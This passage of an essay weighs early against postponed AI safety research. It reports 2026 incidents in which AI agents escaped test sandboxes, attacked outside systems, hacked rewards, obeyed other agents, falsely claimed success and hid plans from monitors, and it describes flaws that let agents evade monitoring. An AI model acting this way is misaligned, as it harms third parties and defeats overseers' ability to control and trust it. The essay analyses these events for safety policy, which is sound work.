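| Cause | Company | Did a remedy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no live monitoring of the tests | Both | Yes. Both already monitored other work |
| Staff saw early signs and let the tests go on | OpenAI | Yes. Clear rules about when to stop a test |
| An Internet connection left open by mistake | Anthropic | Yes. Checking the set-up before each test |
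| Tasks that no model could complete | OpenAI | Mostly. Testers can check that a task has a solution |
| Unknown flaws in the software around the test | OpenAI | Partly. More layers of isolation |
| Reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating | Both | No |
| Agents taking orders from other agents | OpenAI | No general method |
| Reasoning that explains away signs of real harm | Anthropic | No |

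The clearest case is the lack of monitoring during these tests. OpenAI had programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and they covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Still, leaving the monitors off was unnecessary. OpenAI removed other safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do, but a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what a model can do.

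The impossible tasks were also foreseeable. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing those tasks would have made the test safer, but agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary use, so the underlying weakness would have remained.

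Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had started a big security effort in April, but "what this work missed was evaluations". It believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the Internet.

The unsolved problems are much harder to blame on a late start. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed reward hacking in 2016, and OpenAI published its own example around that time. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. Even so, one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

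Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its pre-release audits had not revealed anything so serious. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's confidence in the same general method may therefore not be justified for every model.

### Did late safety work cause the accidents?

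The incidents happened where the companies' safeguards were weakest. Anthropic checked recent tests run inside its own isolated environments and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises that another company had set up and that Anthropic was not watching closely. This pattern supports the claim that missing safety work led to accidents, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because hacking tests with the safeguards turned off are where one would expect the most trouble, however careful the company is.

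Anthropic has also run an experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks on which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. The training was much more concentrated on flawed tasks than normal training, where Anthropic had found problems of various kinds in just over 10% of tasks. But the experiment is direct evidence that skipping quality control on training tasks can produce a dangerous model.

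Anthropic said that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

Evidence on how training led to the Hugging Face attack is weaker. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the safeguards worked. They also had so much material that they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse it, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

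The companies had mostly postponed using methods they already had, and the delays lasted weeks or months. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June without any new research. The 2021 agenda's warning about haste fits these events quite well. The events give less support to its case for starting research years ahead, because researchers started working on reward hacking about ten years ago and still have no reliable solution. A larger effort might have found one, but the incidents can't show that.

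### Why the incidents do not give a rate

It is tempting to count incidents and conclude that AI became more dangerous in 2026. The number that reaches the public is roughly

reported incidents = *N* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the number of times companies run their agents, *p* is the chance that a run harms an outsider, and *q* is the chance that somebody notices and reports it. Suppose *N* grows tenfold in a year, *q* rises from 10% to 50%, and better safety work halves *p*. Reports would then rise 25-fold, although each run had become twice as safe.

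All three have been changing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. The models had also become more capable, which makes changes in *p* hard to interpret, because an older model might have been just as reckless but unable to find a way out.

A company that has never searched its records for incidents has none to report. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer. OpenAI has been reviewing its records since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

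Even one company's figures can give very different incident rates. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run per 23,500 records. Its wider search covered 481 million records of many kinds and found seven such runs, or one per 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the extra records came from work with little chance of causing such an incident.

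Giving successive models the same test avoids most of these difficulties. Anthropic rebuilt a faulty hacking exercise as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop suggests progress, but the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so their behaviour on the real Internet could be better or worse.

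### Two pauses and a shelved model

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It moved staff to security and alignment, and reported significant costs and delays. It also began to require monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The company expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

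Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause. It temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, mostly before July, so the incidents can't have prompted most of those moves.

OpenAI's second pause came in September. A research model had taken advantage of a mistake in the set-up of its environment to get some access to the Internet, and OpenAI responded by halting the training of its strongest models. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

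OpenAI used the time to build training environments that work offline, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also had its own agents look for ways out, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

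Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This counts somewhat against the 2021 agenda's warning about haste, because OpenAI gave up its planned release date when the tests went badly. However, this is only one case, and it followed two embarrassing incidents in three months.

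In September OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would have to predict how a model will behave before it exists. Anthropic's audits had missed serious problems even in models it had already trained, so a convincing safety case may need better methods than developers now have.

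### What companies did alone and what they asked for together

The pauses show that companies have private reasons to be careful. OpenAI stopped training and held back a model although no law required it to, and it bore the cost of the delay. A company whose agents attack third parties risks lawsuits, frightened customers and new regulation.

But both companies concentrated on preventing a repeat of these incidents. They isolated tests, added monitors and retrained models not to cheat or take orders from other agents. OpenAI says it also wants techniques that work against unfamiliar failures, and some of this work may provide them. Hendrycks and colleagues expected too little preparation for unprecedented events, and an attack like the one involving Hugging Face was unprecedented until July.

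The companies also asked for limits that would apply to everyone. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which needs coordination with governments. It wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

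OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. President Trump opposed it, as did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the period METR measured came before the incidents, so the estimate can't show whether the pauses slowed the company down. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its pause in riskier training tasks did not stop all training.

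A cynic could say that a company loses nothing by calling for a general slowdown that never happens, and that a company near the front might benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators is a little more persuasive, because the company gives up some secrecy. Before that commitment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

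Even with much better access, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic's speed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was removed because it was commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. A company that cared only about profit and one that sincerely feared a race would both have removed it.

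The two explanations are compatible. In the race models, developers that share a risk still take some precautions, but fewer than they would if they decided together. Private incentives in 2026 were strong enough to cause training pauses of a few weeks and delay at least one release. Whether a company would give up its lead for a year remains untested.

### Should safety work prevent the warning signs?

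Some people in the field have concluded from the companies' reaction that, if accidents make companies and governments take safety more seriously, preventing small accidents may also prevent the safety efforts that would have followed.

Suppose a company will accept a 10% chance of an embarrassing incident each year, and needs 100 safety researchers to keep the risk at that level. A charity then pays for 30 researchers whose results the company can use. The company now needs only 70 of its own, so it employs only 70. The risk stays at 10%, and the charity has in effect saved the company 30 salaries.

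The argument is stronger if a frightening but limited accident would lead governments to impose strict rules, because preventing that accident may then leave the world less prepared for a larger one. Ordinary safety work could then do slight harm by making AI look safer while the worst dangers remained. People who argue this way would rather fund work that companies are unlikely to do themselves and that leaves the warning signs in place, such as ambitious alignment research, methods for verifying a treaty, and political advocacy. They accept that the reasoning stops applying once AI systems could take control from people, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure.

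Donors should ask what a company would have paid for without them, but complete displacement is a much stronger assumption. If the company drops *d* of its own researchers for each one the charity adds, the net gain is 30 × (1 − *d*) researchers, which is zero only if *d* is 1. If *d* is a half, the gain is 15. Outside research can also make safety cheaper, and companies often buy more of something when its price falls. The example also assumes that the company knows how large its risk is. In June, OpenAI's leaders could not have adjusted their spending to the risk, because the warnings had not reached them.

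A warning can bring money, staff and a pause in training, but it can't immediately supply a method that takes five years to develop. OpenAI could respond quickly in August because it already had monitors to extend, and it says that many of the alignment methods it is now using more widely were in development well before the incident. Without that earlier work, the same warning would have done much less good. Early research and warning signs therefore depend on each other, at least where the research takes a long time.

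Much safety work also makes warning signs easier to see. Anthropic found the overlooked records of the January incident while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, and OpenAI's new monitors should catch attempts that would once have gone unnoticed. The argument applies best to training that removes visible misbehaviour without addressing its cause. Such training is a reasonable concern, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

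Waiting for a clearer warning is also risky. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warnings help only people who are ready to use them. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every part of the spacecraft. The essay says that people had mostly dismissed earlier warnings about AI, and that companies merely retrain a misbehaving model until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

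The pauses of 2026 show that the incidents were not ignored. But unlike NASA's engineers, Anthropic could not find a root cause, and the US president opposed the call for a slowdown. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Wijk and Greenblatt, described it on the blog Planned Obsolescence as a major warning that might be the last. If she is right, holding back useful safety work to let another warning happen would be a bad bet.

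## Leaving safety research to later AI systems

Some people would postpone safety research because they expect AI systems to do it soon, faster and more cheaply than people can, and on the models that need it. This is a better reason than Andrew Ng's. If they are right, AI systems may later do in a few days what would take people a year today. Waiting would also reduce nearsightedness, because researchers could test a dangerous system instead of guessing what it will look like. Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project counted better future tools as a reason to wait, and automated researchers would strengthen that reason.

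### OpenAI's automated researcher

When OpenAI made its 20% pledge in July 2023, it said the new team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to run it at scale and align more capable systems step by step. The company did not expect human-feedback training to be enough to align those systems. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date.

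OpenAI said it would need three things before it could align even the first automated researcher. One was a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help judge them. Another was an automated search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. The third was a test in which it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

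OpenAI wanted people to start this safety research immediately so that machines could later do the rest. It disbanded the team behind this plan in 2024, but other researchers have pursued the idea. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

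Broader evidence came in August 2026 from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Anthropic employs Kirchner and supported Chen through a fellowship, so the company had an interest in the result.

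For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after other agents had surveyed the published research. To test a training method, an agent would describe it in writing before seeing any results, then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their scores and code. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system checked their code for violations.

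The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% had therefore closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another gives 40%, and closing all of it on one and none on the other gives zero. They rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

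For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

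Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the humans, because the humans could not test their ideas and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a researcher who saw such a result would presumably have changed something. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. The strongest researchers at frontier developers might also have done better.

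The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Not counting the chips, five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because people had already defined these failures and built public tests for them. The agents also relied on published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used one approach that built on a 2023 paper. Without the literature survey, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the team ran each version only once. If people had stopped doing safety research in 2020 to wait for automated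 researchers, the agents would have had fewer tests to use and much less published research to draw on.

### Two rejected papers

The same model did much worse on tasks that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is seeing unfamiliar data, a version of the distributional shift problem from the 2016 *Concrete Problems* agenda.

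The two agents each had six days, $3,000 in model fees and money for chips. They ran hundreds of experiments and did all the programming, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Neither spent even half its budget for model fees. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

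A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. But the test covered only two questions. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. They also say that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a measured score. The same is true of safety research, and the case for waiting is much stronger if most of the remaining safety work resembles Chen's ten failures.

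### Ten years of work and a thousand workers

Even very good automated researchers can't do everything at once. Suppose that a share *s* of a research programme has to happen in sequence, and that *N* equally good workers can divide up the rest. Compared with one worker, they finish faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *s* is 0.2, ten workers are 3.6 times as fast as one and a hundred are 4.8 times as fast, but no number of workers is more than 5 times as fast. This table gives the time needed for a programme that would take one worker ten years.

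| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 years | 0.60 years | 0.51 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.08 years | 2.01 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5.01 years | 5 years |

Nobody has measured what share of safety research must be done in sequence, and even a small share could take many years if the whole programme is large. Some people in the field imagine that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 can easily be split among researchers and the other 100 form four sequential chains of 25 years each. One chain is only 2.5% of the labour, but the programme would still take at least 25 years.

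In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes work that extra staff may not speed up, such as clearing up confused concepts, building and debugging complicated tools, and persuading other experts of something counterintuitive. He also argues that a company can't hire good people very quickly. Automated researchers largely solve the hiring problem, since a company can start another thousand copies whenever it has the chips, but some steps must still be done in sequence.

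AI might speed up the sequence as well. If it goes through the sequential part *k* times as fast as a person, the formula becomes

1 / (*s*/*k* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

and the upper limit rises from 1/*s* to *k*/*s*. With *s* = 0.2, *k* = 10 and 1,000 workers, ten years of work takes about eleven weeks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that AI systems might develop better "research taste" much more quickly than people do. A researcher who chooses better experiments may need fewer stages in the first place.

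But AI is unlikely to speed up every step by the same factor *k*. Suppose 18 months of the two years are spent thinking and writing, and the other six on long training runs, observing real users and waiting for human reviewers. If AI does only the thinking and writing ten times as fast, the sequence still takes nearly eight months, and speeding up that part further cannot bring it below six. Faster chips could shorten the training runs, but an experiment on how a model behaves over several weeks of real use takes several weeks.

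### Checking the results

People also have to know whether AI-made safety research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such research could mislead people badly even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Checking that a program runs is easy, but it is much harder to judge whether a laboratory test of honesty predicts what a more capable model will do after release. Developers can't settle the question by releasing a possibly dangerous model and waiting to see if it does harm.

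Eventually somebody has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement. Suppose ten AI-written studies find a model safe, and each study would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous model is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, there is a 5% chance that it is false, and they would all clear a dangerous model if it were, then the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to share assumptions. As a mild example, nearly all of Chen's agents chose the same approach to sycophancy.

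Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Reviewers may also have far more work to read. The paper supports this point more with argument than with measurements, but it cites company tests in which current models misreported their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

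In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight cases the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitors missed, and the final check used the same model as the agents. Adding agents could also make supervision harder, because Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

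Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, as the broken defences against adversarial examples show, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from AI. But attackers could break those defences without harming anyone, and other researchers could learn from the failures. If a company wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe and releases it, the company may be unable to correct the mistake.

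Methods for supervising AI systems' safety research have to exist before a company relies on that research. In a plan like OpenAI's, each generation of AI supplies evidence about the next, so an error in the first generation can carry over to all later ones. Bowkis and colleagues say there has been minimal progress on training agents to do research that people can't reliably judge. If a good method is five years away and capable automated researchers are three years away, a company will spend two years receiving answers it can't check.

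### Using the time when it comes

The same agents can also make AI more capable. Suppose that, at the current pace, a dangerous system and the method for making it safe are both ten years away. If AI makes capability research four times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after two and a half years and the safety method ten months later. Automation helps safety keep up only if it speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research.

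Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next model. Chen and colleagues suspect that models may help alignment researchers less, because feedback on capability is easier to get than feedback on alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each fix would also take days.

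One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that competition was a reason to automate research sooner. At the time, about three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused largely on safety, so perhaps a third of automated research would go to safety. If eight companies had such models two years later, the share might fall to an eighth. The commenter admitted that the argument depended on many assumptions. A third was probably too high, because Anthropic was also building more capable models.

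Byrnes expects researchers who leave safety research until late to be severely rushed, because a less careful rival may release its system first. They might find that a system is deceptive and not know how to fix it, or train it in a way that only makes the deception harder to detect. They might also discover that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

The record so far suggests his worry is justified. The training pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, far less than two years of sequential work would require. OpenAI's alignment team was short of chips, and an automated team would need many more because its workers would run on them. But if AI can shorten the sequential work from two years to two months, a company is much more likely to wait for it.

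### What to do now and what to leave

Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can check each line of a system's code for dangerous bugs before the code exists. If a safety project depends on knowing how future AI will work, he would rather have researchers prepare for several possible answers, or do something else for now, than hurry to find out. He says that speeding up AI to start the final stage of safety research sooner is like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for a few years. A critic replied that hardly anyone proposes speeding up AI for this reason, and people can favour waiting without wanting to speed anything up.

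Reasonable versions of the two positions would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Work | People who would wait | People who would start now |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check AI-made research | Now | Now |
| Tests for known failures | Now, so that agents have something to aim at | Now |
| Fixes for failures that tests already measure | Mostly leave to agents | Use agents as soon as they are good enough |
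| Clearing up concepts and looking for unknown failures | Later, with better models to study | Now, because it may take years |
| Complicated safety tools | Later, when AI can build them quickly | Now, because testing them takes time |
| Checks on the code of a particular future system | Later | Later |

They disagree most about conceptual work. If people do it now and AI could later have done it in a week, they will have wasted some money and the time of scarce researchers, who could have worked on ways to check AI-made research. If they leave it and AI turns out to be bad at it, as Kirgis's agents were at open-ended questions, spending more money won't make up for the lost years.

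The formula also suggests that people should do the sequential work first. In the ten-year programme with two years of sequential work, a hundred automated researchers need 25 months if they start from nothing. If people have already completed 18 months of the sequential work, they need seven. If people have instead completed 18 months of the work that can be shared out, the automated researchers save less than a week.
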